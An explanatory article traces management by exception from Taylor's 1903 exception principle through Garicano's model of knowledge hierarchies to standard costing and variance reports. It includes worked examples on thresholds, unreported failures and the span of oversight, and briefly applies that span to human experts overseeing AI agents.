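# Taylor's exception principle and the history of management by exception

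## How management by exception works

Management by exception divides work between a superior and subordinates. An organisation sets an expected result for each kind of ordinary work, which subordinates do on their own. The superior hears only about cases where the actual result differs from the expected one by more than an agreed amount. The American engineer Frederick Taylor named this idea the exception principle in 1903. Cost accountants, the finance departments of large corporations, quality engineers and the designers of computer reports later adapted it to their own needs. Managers still use it in monthly budget reports and project management, and economists and computer scientists now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little direction along the way.

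### From standard to response

Management control needs an expectation and a measurement. Kenneth Merchant observed in *The Control Function of Management* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1982) that advice on control usually describes a process of measurement and feedback that begins with setting standards. Management by exception adds a filter between the measurement and the manager.

Suppose a manager runs twenty depots for a delivery firm. The firm first sets a standard, the expected cost, time, quantity or result against which it will compare actual performance. Here the standard is a budget of $100,000 a month for each depot. The firm also sets a threshold, the size of departure from the standard at which a case counts as an exception. Here the threshold is $10,000 over budget. At the end of March, an accounts clerk compares each depot's spending with its budget. Two depots exceed the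 threshold, with spending of $118,000 and $112,000, and the clerk reports them to the manager. The other eighteen form the routine flow, the ordinary work that stays within the threshold and that the manager does not see.

The manager then telephones the two depots. If one has wasted fuel, its staff must change what they do. If the landlord has permanently raised the rent, the $100,000 standard is out of date and the firm must change it. The firm repeats the procedure in April with the correction in place.

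The exact form of the threshold determines which cases reach the manager. AccountingTools' *Management by exception definition* gives the example of a controller who reports expenses that exceed the expected amount by the greater of $10,000 or 20%. For a depot with a budget of $100,000, the threshold would be $20,000, and the controller would report neither of the two overspending depots. For a small depot with a budget of $30,000, 20% is only $6,000, so the $10,000 figure applies, and the depot could overspend by nearly a third without being reported.

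PRINCE2, a method for running projects, uses tolerances instead of a single threshold. A project can have one each for time, cost, quality, scope, risk and benefit, and when work goes outside a tolerance, the project manager sends an exception report to the project board. PRINCE2 wiki's *Manage by Exception* defines tolerances as limits of delegated authority. A threshold therefore determines how far a subordinate may go without asking, as well as what the superior reviews. For example, the head of a depot that is $6,000 over budget but still within the threshold needs nobody's permission.

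The depot manager's rule catches only overspending, but an exception is any departure from the standard, in either direction, that is large enough to report to a superior. The rule would miss a depot that spent only $80,000 in March. That depot may have found a cheaper way to run its vans, which the other nineteen could copy, or it may have stopped servicing the vans.

### False alarms and misses

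The filter can raise a false alarm, reporting a case as an exception although nothing is wrong. This would happen if the depot that spent $118,000 had simply paid its yearly insurance premium in March. The filter can also miss a real problem, for example if a depot that spent $99,000 had put off brake repairs on four vans.

If the firm lowers the threshold to $5,000, the manager will catch some previously missed problems but will also make more telephone calls about insurance premiums. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. No spending threshold, however low, would reveal the problem with the brakes, because the depot's spending was within its budget. The firm would have to measure something else to catch it.

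In *Management by Exception*, Simpson (1971) described how the office in charge of the US Army's M60 tank reviewed supplies of the tank's filters. One army command managed 25 types of filter. The computer had no record for four of them, and four more appeared to have less stock than the safety level. The other 17 were in good order, which left eight to investigate. Enquiries cleared all eight. One filter without a record had a new stock number, and another supply centre managed the other three. Of the four with low stock, two met the safety level once the staff counted pending stock movements, one had a wrong figure in the records, and a recent purchase had already restocked the last. The four low-stock cases were therefore false alarms about shortages, though the review did lead the office to correct its records.

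The seventeen filters that passed deserve as much attention. One of the low-stock warnings came from a recorded figure that was too low. If a figure had been too high, a filter could have been out of stock and still passed. Simpson mentions no check for this; the office considered the seventeen good and turned to the trouble areas. Management by exception has this weakness in general, because people investigate false alarms and remember the wasted time, but usually don't investigate a miss until something fails. A manager who adjusts the threshold from experience will therefore have plenty of evidence for raising it and very little for lowering it.

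### The case for seeing less

The usual defence of hiding eighteen depots from the manager who answers for them is that a manager's attention is scarce and reading about ordinary work uses it up. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the general argument in a 1971 essay, from which Conversable Economist (2015) reprints long extracts. He wrote that information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. In organisations, he argued, a computer or a new department eases the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out, and a management information system should aim to reduce the time managers must spend receiving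 information.

The depots' exception report easily passes that test. If a monthly statement takes half an hour to read carefully, twenty take ten hours and two take one. A summary would also save time, but it could hide variation between depots. Average spending across the twenty depots might be exactly on budget while two overspend and two others underspend by the same amount. The exception report preserves such individual cases but leaves out the overall picture.

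Managers do not seem to have any more attention to spare than when Simon wrote. In a Gartner survey that Fortune (2026) reported, 75% of human resources leaders believed that managers were already overwhelmed by their expanding responsibilities. The survey measured these leaders' opinions, not managers' time, but the result fits the complaint that the exception principle has always been meant to address.

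### How many people one superior can serve

The economist Luis Garicano turned the argument about attention into a formal model in 2000. As Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg restate it in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (2014), each worker meets one problem per period and produces something if they know the solution. Otherwise, the worker can ask a superior, which takes up some of the superior's time whether or not the superior knows the answer. Learning solutions costs money, so teaching everybody everything would be wasteful, and the firm has to decide who learns what.

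Garicano concludes that workers should learn to solve the common problems and superiors the rare ones. He proves this with an exchange argument. For example, the depot staff might know how to settle a customs dispute, which comes up once a year, while only the manager knows how to reroute a late van, which comes up every day. If the two skills are equally hard to learn, swapping them changes neither the cost of training nor the range of problems the firm can solve, but the staff then need the manager's help once a year instead of every day. Any arrangement in which superiors know how to solve the more common problems can be improved in this way, so the best arrangement is management by exception.

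The model also gives the span, the number of subordinates that one superior can serve. If workers fail to solve a share q of their problems and each referral takes a share h of the superior's time, then n workers make nq referrals, which use hnq of that time. This total cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible span is n = 1/(hq). Ide and Talamàs (2023) use the same condition in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*.

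If the period is a week and each referral takes half a working day, then h = 0.1. When workers fail on a fifth of their problems (q = 0.2), one superior can serve 50 of them. If training cuts the failures to one in twenty (q = 0.05), the span rises to 200. The superior handles ten referrals a week in both cases. A wide span therefore suggests a competent workforce, provided that the workers refer every problem they fail to solve.

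Suppose instead that a share u of the failures goes unreported. This illustration is not one of Garicano's results. The superior then receives only nq(1-u) referrals, and the apparent span rises to 1/(hq(1-u)). With u = 0.2 and the better workforce, the apparent span is 250.

| Share of problems that workers fail to solve (q) | Share of failures unreported (u) | Share of problems that reach the superior | Apparent span (h = 0.1) |
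|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 250 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 250 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 200 |

The superior cannot tell from referrals how the workers behind the two spans of 250 differ, because ten problems a week arrive in either case. One group has solved everything else, while the other has left two or three failures a week unresolved and unreported. The bottom row shows a worse case, in which workers who fail on a fifth of their problems and conceal three quarters of those failures produce exactly the same referrals as trained workers who fail on a twentieth and conceal none. A firm that takes the absence of further referrals as a sign of competence may give the superior still more people to look after.

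In the model, someone could still notice an unsolved problem because it yields no output and so reduces the total. In practice, a failure often looks like finished work for a while, as when vans with bad brakes keep delivering parcels.

The same formula gives the number of AI agents per human expert in the firms that Ide and Talamàs consider, where agents do the routine work and the expert handles the problems they cannot solve. If each agent solved 95% of its problems and h = 0.1, one expert could serve 200 agents, provided the expert did not have to oversee their routine work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) more cautiously considers how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The simple formula includes neither fatigue nor error. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a model that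 includes the time experts spend overseeing AI-guided work. In that model, the span can drop suddenly when a firm adopts the technology, because the firm then employs less knowledgeable workers and more of their tasks need an expert's oversight.

### What the principle depends on

Management by exception works only if subordinates recognise and report problems, their superior understands the ordinary work, and the threshold for an exception is sound. The history of the practice since 1903 includes tests of each condition.

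In Garicano's model, a worker who cannot solve a problem knows that he can't, but a depot clerk who enters a bill under the wrong month may not realize that anything is wrong. Reporting a problem is a separate difficulty from recognizing it, and Garicano took it up later. In *Referrals*, Garicano and Santos (2004) studied what happens when the person who first examines an opportunity learns more about it than anyone who might take it over. If that person is underqualified to handle it, a fixed-price contract fails to bring about an efficient referral, because the recipient has reason to suspect that the sender keeps the good cases and passes on the poor ones. They studied contracts for passing on opportunities rather than the reporting of bad news inside a firm, but in both settings the only person who has seen the case decides whether to refer it.

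It is less obvious that a superior needs to understand ordinary work, and versions of the model differ on this. In Garicano's original, superiors and workers have no knowledge in common, because teaching the manager what depot workers already know would be a waste. In Ide and Talamàs's version, the superior can solve every problem the workers can, as well as harder ones. The original looks efficient as long as workers report every failure. When some failures go unreported, a manager who knows depot work has an advantage, since she can notice that a hard winter has passed without a single report of a breakdown. She can also tell whether $118,000 is alarming for a depot in March, and whether $100,000 was ever a sensible budget.

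Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that writers had recommended management by exception for years but had said very little about what an exception is. He argued that nobody can manage by exception without a definition, and defined an exception as a significant change with an identifiable cause. Anyone setting a threshold still has to decide what counts as "significant", a question statisticians had been working on since the 1920s. A sound threshold also has to apply to a measure that detects the problem, and it has to work even when the people being measured would rather not cross it. A depot head who is $9,000 over budget on 30 March, with a $2,000 repair bill to pay, has an obvious reason to wait until April to pay it.

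## Taylor's exception principle and the planning department

Frederick Taylor developed his methods as a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in the 1880s, and later as a consultant to other manufacturers. *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1903), a paper for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, devotes one of its more than 450 paragraphs to the exception principle. That paragraph reappears almost word for word in the 1911 book version. The principle therefore predates Taylor's far more famous book, *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), which only names it in a list of his system's mechanisms, between the planning department and the slide rule.

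### What the manager receives

Taylor describes a manager "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, who thinks he must initial or stamp every one and believes that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor wanted him instead to receive only condensed reports that covered every element of the management and always included figures for comparison. An assistant should first go over them all and point out the exceptions to past averages or to standards, "both the especially good and especially bad". The manager can then see in a few minutes how the business is progressing, and spend the time he saves on broad policy and on studying the "character and fitness" of the important men under him.

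For the delivery firm with twenty depots, Taylor's assistant would give the manager a sheet showing every depot's spending beside last year's figures, with a mark against the two that went more than $10,000 over budget and any that had spent unusually little. If the other eighteen had each gone $7,000 over budget, a list of exceptions would leave them out because none had crossed the $10,000 threshold, but the sheet would show another $126,000 of overspending.

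Later versions often dropped these features. The controller in AccountingTools' example reports only expenses above a limit, so the manager no longer sees the whole business or the good results. A fixed limit also replaces the assistant's judgement. Taylor never says how large an exception must be, so the assistant decides. An assistant who knows that a depot closed for half of March can flag it for still spending its usual $100,000 that month, which no spending limit would catch. But the manager then depends on what one assistant notices, and Taylor does not say who checks the assistant.

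Past averages and standards can lead to opposite conclusions, though Taylor also writes as if they would serve equally well. He describes a type of steel forging that machinists at Midvale had turned for several years at a rate of four or five a day. After timing each part of the job, he concluded that ten a day were possible. In 1884 he introduced a differential rate of 35 cents per forging for a man who finished ten in a day and 25 cents for one who finished fewer, and the men were soon making ten. An assistant who compared output with past averages would have seen nothing unusual in five forgings a day, although the men could make twice as many.

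### Reports before Taylor

Taylor did not present the principle as his own invention. He wrote that it was coming into use in isolated cases, mostly among people who did not recognise it as a general principle.

American railroads had relied on systematic reports since the 1850s, because no superintendent could watch several hundred miles of track. Daniel McCallum, general superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad, had his staff telegraph the positions of trains every hour, with the reasons for any delay. In the 1870s Albert Fink of the Louisville and Nashville Railroad calculated what it cost to move one ton of freight one mile on each of the company's lines, so that he could compare them and look for the reason when one cost more than another.

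Factories adopted such methods later. Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, describes a movement of late nineteenth-century engineers who wanted to replace factory managers' informal habits with administrative systems. They wrote about cost accounting, production schedules and incentive pay in engineering journals before Taylor became well known. Taylor credited Captain Henry Metcalfe with introducing a complete card system for shop returns at the government's Frankford Arsenal.

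### How the planning department made exceptions visible

An assistant can mark departures from a standard only if somebody has set one, and in most machine shops nobody knew how long a job ought to take. Taylor's remedy was time study, in which an observer splits a job into small elements, times each with a stopwatch, and adds up the results. For a man moving earth with a wheelbarrow, Taylor lists the elements as filling the barrow, starting off, wheeling it full, dumping and turning, wheeling it back empty, and dropping it to start shovelling again. If one trip takes t minutes and the barrow holds L cubic feet, a cubic yard (27 cubic feet) takes 27/L trips. If loosening a cubic yard with a pick takes p minutes, the working time per cubic yard is p + 27t/L. The observer then adds an allowance for rest and unavoidable delay, which took up roughly a quarter of the time in Taylor's example.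 Because the same elements recur in many jobs, Taylor thought that fifty or sixty of them would be enough to set times for thousands of shovelling jobs.

Taylor preferred to time first-class men working at their best and then set a task well above average performance. One sample instruction card gives a "proper time" of 65 minutes for a job, but a man doing it for the first time earns the bonus if he finishes within 108 minutes. The card therefore separates the standard from the threshold for the bonus, and a machinist who takes 100 minutes on his first attempt still earns the bonus despite being far from the standard.

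The instruction card also specified the drawing, the tools, the depth and number of cuts, the speed of the machine and the time for each operation. To write one for overhauling boilers, Taylor did the chipping and cleaning himself. He reports that the cost of overhauling a set of boilers fell from $62 to $11. He also introduced special tools, protective pads and piece rates for the job, so the saving was not due to the card alone.

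Under the usual arrangement, a single foreman planned the work, supervised its speed and quality, disciplined the men and set their pay. Taylor thought this impossible for one person, who would simply attend to whatever seemed most urgent that day. He divided the work among eight kinds of functional foremen, each responsible for one part of it:

| Place | Functional foreman | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
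| Planning room | Order of work and route clerk | The order of jobs and their path through the shop |
| Planning room | Instruction card clerk | Written directions for each job |
| Planning room | Time and cost clerk | Returns of time and cost |
| Planning room | Shop disciplinarian | Lateness, disobedience and each man's record |
| Shop | Gang boss | Preparing work and setting it in the machine |
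| Shop | Speed boss | Cutting tools and machine speeds |
| Shop | Inspector | Quality |
| Shop | Repair boss | Care of the machines |

This made departures easier to notice, because someone was now looking for each kind. For example, an inspector with no production target has little reason to overlook a scratched forging.

The planning department brought the standards and the returns together. Its balance clerk posted stock movements every day and notified the purchasing agent when an item fell below a set figure. Another member kept a timetable of every report due and pestered anyone who was late, so that a missing report would attract attention. Clerks closed the books every month and entered the cost of each product on a comparative sheet, a practice cost accountants later developed into standard costing. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, one planning room ran a machine shop more than a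 quarter of a mile long. Taylor claimed that, in theory, a works with such a department could run smoothly even if its manager went away for a month.

This system required many clerks. Taylor answered complaints about the expense by comparing companies in the same line of business. Three very successful ones employed one "non-producer", such as a clerk, foreman or salesman, for every six or seven manual workers, while a notoriously bad one had only one for every eleven. Four companies are too few to show that clerks made the difference, but the figures do show that companies using the exception principle saved managers reading time by paying other people to read.

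### Complete returns and honest ones

The planning department depended on written returns from workmen, who had little reason to fill them in, so Taylor tied their pay to completing them. Each man wrote his time or piecework earnings on the same card as the information the planners wanted. The card went through the route clerk, the balance clerk and the cost clerk on its way to the pay sheet. If anything was missing, a clerk sent the card back, and nobody entered the man's pay until he had completed it. Taylor recommended the same rule for inspectors, gang bosses and clerks, with a pay coupon attached to each report.

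This should prevent blank returns, but not false ones. A clerk can see an empty line but cannot easily tell when a workman has blamed bad steel for a forging he spoiled himself.

Taylor dealt with that problem more directly at a bicycle-ball factory in Fitchburg, Massachusetts. About 120 young women rolled small steel balls over the backs of their hands under a strong light and picked out those with dents, scratches, cracks or soft spots. Taylor recounts that before encouraging them to work faster, the management had four trusted inspectors re-examine some of the previous day's lots. The foreman changed the lot numbers so that the inspectors could not tell whose work they had. Every two or three days he also slipped in a lot containing a known number of defective balls to test the inspectors themselves.

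This is a rare case of a manager deliberately looking for misses, whereas the office that reviewed the Army's tank filters simply accepted those that passed. At Fitchburg, the foreman could count how many faults the inspectors had missed, and he based their extra pay on accuracy. Eventually 35 women did the work of 120, partly because the firm had replaced slower inspectors, and the balls sold under the old system had included 58% more defective ones than those sold under the new. The method works only where someone can prepare a test case whose right answer is known in advance, which is easier with steel balls than with a manager's monthly accounts.

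### The illustrations Taylor promised

Taylor ends his paragraph on the exception principle by promising further illustrations, but he never mentions it by name again. The only case to which he applies the name comes earlier in the book and concerns disputes between functional foremen, not reports. When two foremen disagree, for instance over where the gang boss's job ends and the speed boss's begins, each sends for his own superior. If the superiors cannot agree, the case goes to the assistant superintendent, whose decisions gradually build up an unwritten code for the shop. Each ruling should therefore reduce the number of disputes that reach him later.

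Taylor comes closest to illustrating the principle later, when he discusses the bonus. Under ordinary piecework, he writes, men can slow down considerably without the management noticing. But a man with a daily task loses his bonus as soon as he falls short, which brings the shortfall to the management's attention.

Taylor's own account of the Midvale forgings suggests that this warning could easily fail. During a general wage cut in 1893, someone mistakenly replaced the job's differential rate with a flat 25 cents per forging. Output fell from ten a day to between six and eight, and stayed there for several years. Taylor tells the story to prove the value of the differential rate, but it also shows that a large departure from a known standard could go uncorrected for years.

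A report showing only the cost of each forging might not have alerted a manager to the drop in output. If running the lathe still cost $3.37 a day, as in Taylor's earlier figures, each forging would have cost 69 cents at ten a day, 73 cents at seven and 67 cents at eight. At eight a day, the cost of each forging would therefore have fallen by 2 cents even though output had fallen by a fifth.

Taylor also noticed that people adjust their behavior to a threshold. Some shops punished a workman only when his "bad marks" for the week or month passed a certain number. Taylor found that some men deliberately collected close to the maximum.

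### What firms adopted

Nelson writes that Taylor offered an integrated system, while most manufacturers wanted solutions to specific problems. They were chiefly interested in time study and incentive pay, which many machine-shop owners introduced to raise output and draw their workers away from trade unions. Owners could use both without adopting the exception principle, which required an assistant to mark up comparative reports.

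Nelson also observed, as late as 1992, that historians had little information about how companies operated under scientific management. Taylor's paragraph records what he recommended and is only weak evidence of how factories worked, so it is hard to say how many managers ever received reports in the form he described.

### Why would a workman report a problem?

Taylor wanted to remove "all possible brain work" from the shop floor. When Taylor presented his paper in 1903, Frederick Halsey, an engineer with a rival premium pay scheme, objected that this stopped the workman from using his intelligence. Halsey's scheme let the workman choose his method and rewarded him for thinking. He could not see why Taylor should pay a bonus to someone who had only followed instructions.

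Halsey was arguing about pay, but his objection also applies to reporting. A machinist who plans his own job must notice a bad drawing or an unsuitable tool, while one who follows a card can leave these problems to the planning room. He will probably complain if the card allows too little time, since he stands to lose his bonus, and Taylor made a foreman responsible for clearing up difficulties with the instructions. But if the card allows too much time, he gains by keeping quiet.

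In his reply to Halsey, Taylor argued that divided control over the speed of work led to quarrels, and that work went more smoothly when one side had sole control. His own system gave that control to the management, while Halsey's gave it to the men. He recommended Halsey's plan to employers unwilling to take the trouble to introduce his own. He defended the bonus as payment for extra effort. Under older systems, he said, workmen deliberately worked slowly to mislead the management about how fast a job could be done. Time study was meant to ensure that the management did not have to rely on their word. It helps determine how fast a job can be done, but an observer who has left will not see a fault that appears the following week.

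Taylor came closer to answering the objection in 1911. He conceded that workmen might seem to have less incentive to use their ingenuity, since they could no longer choose their own tools and methods. He said managers should encourage suggestions and test them, by experiment if necessary. Any method that proved markedly better should become the standard for the whole establishment, and the man who proposed it should receive full credit and a cash premium.

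This gives a workman a reason to report an improvement but offers him nothing for reporting a mistake, least of all his own. Taylor wanted each man to feel free to discuss his troubles with his superiors, and thought that workmen would rather be blamed than "passed by day after day without a word". But when a man got into trouble with one of his bosses, the shop disciplinarian interviewed him, and the disciplinarian also kept the record of his defects and advised on his wages.

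## Standard costs and variance reports

Taylor gave workmen little reason to report their own mistakes. Standard costing, which engineers and accountants developed between about 1900 and the 1930s, made firms less dependent on such reports, because wasted steel and wasted hours raise costs whether or not anyone reports them. The firm works out in advance what a product should cost and compares the actual cost with that figure. Accountants call the difference a variance. A manager with a monthly list of variances can ask about only the large ones.

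Time study had given Taylor's planners standards in minutes, but accountants needed them in dollars. They also needed standards for materials, power and machines, and someone had to fit all of these into the firm's books.

### Emerson's objection to past costs

Harrington Emerson, an American engineer who advised railroads and factories on efficiency, set out the idea of standard costs in a series of magazine articles in 1908 and 1909. The book version, *Efficiency as a Basis for Operation and Wages* (Emerson, 1914), contrasts it with most firms' practice of adding up a job's cost after finishing it. Emerson wanted firms to decide beforehand what a job should cost, and then to divide the actual spending into standard expense and avoidable loss.

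He tells of a railroad vice-president who compared two similar types of locomotive before ordering more. Repairs cost 14 cents a mile for the type used in the west and 10 cents for the type used in the east, so the vice-president leaned towards the eastern type. But the western repair shops were working at 50% efficiency and the eastern ones at 80%. With efficient repairs, the western type would have cost 7 cents a mile and the eastern type 8.

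Emerson also described management by exception going wrong for lack of standards. A superintendent receives the costs of several thousand operations a month or two after the work and has no time to read them, so he hands them to a clerk. The clerk applies what Emerson calls "the method of exceptions", passing any cost close to the previous one and noting any that has changed a lot. If slow workers do a job one month in a well-run shop, and good workers do it another month in a badly run one, the two costs may be identical. The clerk then passes both, although by Emerson's reckoning each is 25% too high.

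Meanwhile the clerk has missed a real problem and is investigating why surfacing a slide valve cost $37.00 in one month and $3.65 in another. The foreman replies that the small, quick machine was busy, or that it was an emergency job and the customer had to pay for it. The inquiry, which may well have been prompted by a false alarm, saves no money, and the clerk soon loses interest in his work.

Emerson's remedy was to inspect the work and estimate what it should cost. In his main example, a railroad spends $3 million a year on repairs to locomotives that run 30 million miles, or 10 cents a mile. Test inspections suggest that 6 cents would be enough, so the auditor reports that as the standard and the other 4 cents as preventable waste. Emerson advised the railroad's president to watch the efficiency figure instead of the cost per mile. A severe winter might justify raising the standard to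 10 cents, while in an easy year a cost of 5 cents could still be twice the standard.

Standards did not help if people charged costs to the wrong place. One locomotive stood in a repair shop for three months waiting for a steel plate. The workers knew its number and charged to it any time they could not otherwise account for, until the total passed $5,000. A superintendent relying on an exception report would have investigated the locomotive instead of the workers' idle time. At another firm, Emerson found that somebody had charged the cost of an accidentally killed cow to tool maintenance. Once that account had a standard, he wrote, people charged such items to other accounts.

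### How Whitmore and Harrison built standards into the accounts

Emerson thought standards should reach managers as costs. *The Sixth Principle*, a chapter of his later book *The Twelve Principles of Efficiency* that a blog reprinted in 2013, explains that everyone understands the language of costs but only a few understand the language of efficiency. He left the bookkeeping to others. An online extract from the same book (2016) calculates total cost as the quantity of materials times their price, plus hours of labour times the wage rate, plus hours of equipment use times an hourly charge. Emerson adds that cost accounting can be developed from this formula "very simply and easily".

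The accountant John Whitmore was already working on the details. His *Shoe Factory Cost Accounts* (Whitmore, 1908) appeared in the *Journal of Accountancy*, and a 1984 collection reprints it with five of his other articles from 1906 to 1908. In *Management accounting*, a survey of the field's history, Fleischman and McLean write that earlier historians credited Whitmore with describing a standard cost system in detail. Whitmore drew on Taylor and on Alexander Hamilton Church, an English engineer who had worked out how to charge machine time to products. Whitmore's own contributions concerned idle time and variations in the use of materials.

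G. Charter Harrison, an English chartered accountant who had moved to the United States, put such a system into a factory. In 1909 he was controller of a nut and bolt company near New York when its president hired Emerson. Harrison recalled four decades later, in letters printed in *Costing pioneers* (Solomons, 1994), that Emerson had called him the first qualified accountant to take the least interest in standard costs and had urged him to develop them. Harrison then joined the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, and in 1911 he designed a standard cost system for the Boss Manufacturing Company of Kewanee, Illinois, the country's largest maker of work gloves.

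Harrison published his method in articles between 1918 and 1920 and collected them in *Cost Accounting to Aid Production* (Harrison, 1921). He had worked hard for years to turn Emerson's ideas into accounts, and he writes that it was "a distinct shock" when Emerson remarked how simple this was. Emerson's systems had mainly measured inefficiency, but Harrison made standards part of the regular cost accounts, so clerks could calculate variances every month from set formulas.

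Harrison had seen a manufacturer that kept its estimates outside the books leave the cost of the wheels out of its estimate for a tractor. He was also less demanding than Emerson about where standards came from. A firm without tests of its own could often start from past results and replace them later, since it could tell even from an incorrect standard whether costs were rising or falling. A firm that started this way would at first repeat the old mistake of treating past waste as normal.

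### Who was first?

Harrison wrote in 1951 that he knew of no complete standard cost system earlier than the one at Boss, and Solomons accepts the claim. It depends largely on Harrison's own recollection and on the word "complete", since Whitmore had described a system in print three years before the one at Boss.

Historians also disagree about the origin of the formulas for analysing variances. Solomons dates the first set to 1920. Tai (田井, 1979), in a Japanese study of *The Engineering Magazine* and cost control, also dates Harrison's article on the formulas, which distinguished thirteen kinds of variance, to 1920. Martin, in a timeline of accounting history, dates the first published equations to 1918, credits Emerson as well as Harrison, and places the beginnings of variance analysis around 1900.

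Comparing costs with a standard is much older. In 1889 George Norton, an English accountant, published a bookkeeping system for textile mills that compared the cost of each process with the price an outside firm would charge for it. Solomons calls this the nearest thing to standard costing in the nineteenth century. Fleischman and McLean go back further, to the Royal Soap Factory of Seville, which in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries set standards for materials and labour to calculate a "just price" for soap, and called in outside experts to observe the tests. During the Industrial Revolution, the English steam engine makers Boulton and Watt based labour standards on time and motion study, though they rounded the standards badly and seldom revised them.

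Fleischman and McLean regard variance analysis as the real novelty of the scientific management period. But they also cite evidence that French managers were analysing the causes of cost variations by the late 1830s, so even variance analysis had precedents. Harrison has a stronger claim to the formulas and to a routine that applied them throughout a firm's accounts.

### Separating price from quantity

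Emerson had already seen why a single variance was not enough. One of his shops spent $26,100 a year on power, using 435 horsepower at $60 each. He thought it should need only 300 horsepower at $43.33 each, or $13,000. The foreman could stop his department wasting power but could not control what the power cost to produce, so Emerson made a specialist responsible for the cost per horsepower and left the foreman responsible for the amount used. He reported that the shop achieved the whole saving.

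Accountants came to make the same division with two formulas:

- Price variance = actual quantity × (actual price − standard price)
- Quantity variance = (actual quantity − standard quantity) × standard price

A positive result is unfavourable, because it means that the firm spent more than the standard. A negative result is favourable.

Suppose each unit of a product should take 2 kg of material at $5 per kg. In one month a factory makes 1,000 units, using 2,150 kg bought at $4.80 per kg.

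| | Quantity | Price per kg | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for 1,000 units | 2,000 kg | $5.00 | $10,000 |
| Actual | 2,150 kg | $4.80 | $10,320 |

The price variance is 2,150 × (−$0.20), or $430 favourable. The quantity variance is 150 × $5, or $750 unfavourable. Together they come to $320 unfavourable, which matches the difference between the two costs.

The formulas value the extra 150 kg at the standard price, so a change in the purchase price does not affect how wasteful the workshop appears. The purchasing agent's price variance covers every kilogram bought, including the 150 kg the workshop should not have needed. If the accountant used the standard quantity instead, the price variance would be $400, and the remaining $30 would be assigned to neither the purchasing agent nor the workshop.

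### What the total hides

Suppose the manager wants to hear about any material cost more than 5% above standard. The total of $10,320 is only 3.2% above, so the clerk does not report it. But the factory used 7.5% more material than the standard allows, so a clerk who applies the same 5% threshold to quantity alone will report an exception.

The manager therefore sees different results depending on whether the clerk combines the figures before or after applying the threshold. In this case the low price offsets more than half the cost of the waste in the combined figure. If the price returns to $5 the next month and the workshop keeps wasting as much, the total will be 7.5% over standard and the manager will hear of a problem for the first time. Since only the price has changed, he may well blame the supplier.

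Overspending on one material is harder to see in a larger total. If the factory buys nine other materials, each at exactly its standard cost of $10,000, the month's material bill is 0.3% over standard. A director who sees only that figure would not notice the overspending even if the price had stayed at $5, when it would be 0.75%.

Dividing the figures more finely also produces more false alarms. If a manager receives fifty lines a month, and ordinary fluctuations push one in twenty past the threshold, he will have two or three false alarms to investigate each month. Statisticians later offered better rules for choosing which variances to investigate.

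Listing each variance on a separate line does not identify its cause either. The cheap material may have been brittle, so the workshop had to throw more of it away. The purchasing agent would then get credit for saving $430 and the foreman would have to explain a loss of $750, although the agent had caused both. A manager is more likely to suspect this if he sees the two figures side by side than if he sees only the unfavourable one.

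### When output changes

The example compares actual use with the standard for the 1,000 units the factory made. A fixed budget instead allows one amount for the month, whatever the output. If the factory budgeted $10,000 of material for 1,000 units and then made 1,200, it would spend $12,000 without wasting anything, and the clerk would report it as 20% over budget.

Material costs rise in step with output, but rent and a foreman's salary do not. A flexible budget therefore separates the two kinds of cost:

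Allowed cost = fixed cost + (variable cost per unit × units made)

Suppose the factory's other expenses are $6,000 a month in fixed costs plus $4 per unit. At the planned output of 1,000 units, both kinds of budget allow $10,000. The table shows what happens in a slow month and a busy one.

| Units made | Actual spending | Compared with fixed budget of $10,000 | Flexible budget | Compared with flexible budget |
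|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | $9,900 | 1% under | $9,200 | 7.6% over |
| 1,200 | $10,700 | 7% over | $10,800 | 0.9% under |

With a 5% threshold, the fixed budget raises a false alarm in the busy month and misses real overspending in the slow one.

Accountants discussed this problem as the cost of idleness. Harrison complained that firms usually spread all of a month's spending over whatever they had produced, which hid the cost of an idle factory in the cost of its goods. If the factory spends exactly the $9,200 that 800 units should need, each unit carries $11.50 of expense instead of the usual $10. The foreman then appears to be 15% over standard, even though the increase comes from low sales.

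Tai describes a solution that the engineer N. T. Ficker proposed in 1915 and 1916. If a factory ran at 60% of its normal output, Ficker would charge it with its variable costs and only 60% of its fixed costs. He would charge the rest to a separate account, for which general management was responsible. In the month of 800 units, the factory would bear $3,200 of variable cost and $4,800 of fixed cost, which again comes to $10 a unit, and general management would have to explain the remaining $1,200. A flexible budget allows the factory the full $6,000, because the rent stays the same when orders fall. Under either method, the foreman does not have to answer for a lack of orders.

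The result also depends on what counts as normal output. According to Tai, this standard gradually loosened during the 1910s, from Church's full capacity to Ficker's normal output, which Tai takes to be roughly a past average, and then to the attainable output that Harrison preferred. Suppose a factory could make 1,250 units at full capacity, usually makes 1,000, and this month makes 900. The share of its fixed cost attributed to idleness is 28%, or $1,680, if the standard is full capacity, but 10%, or $600, if the standard is usual output. A manager could turn a large exception into a small one by changing the standard, and the people who supplied the figures could do the same by padding them.

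A flexible budget can also hide a fall in output that deserves attention. When the machinists at Midvale slowed from ten forgings a day to eight, a flexible budget would have been adjusted to eight, so someone would still have had to compare output with a standard.

### Harrison's one-page report

Harrison explicitly applied the "principle of exceptions" to cost reports. He had investigated the cost systems of about a hundred factories, and he complained that executives often received enough monthly statements to fill a thick book. Most of the statements listed expenses without a standard, so the reader had to compare each item with the previous month's figure.

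He proposed a single sheet of letter paper with no more than fifty figures. The top of the sheet showed the total actual cost, the total standard cost and the difference between them. The rest divided that difference by cause. Direct labour had one line for wage rates and another for operator efficiency, while supplies had one for price and another for consumption. Changes in output had four lines, for the number of working days in the month, idle time, the number of operators and their efficiency. If salaries had risen, the executive could turn to a supporting statement that showed which departments and positions were responsible.

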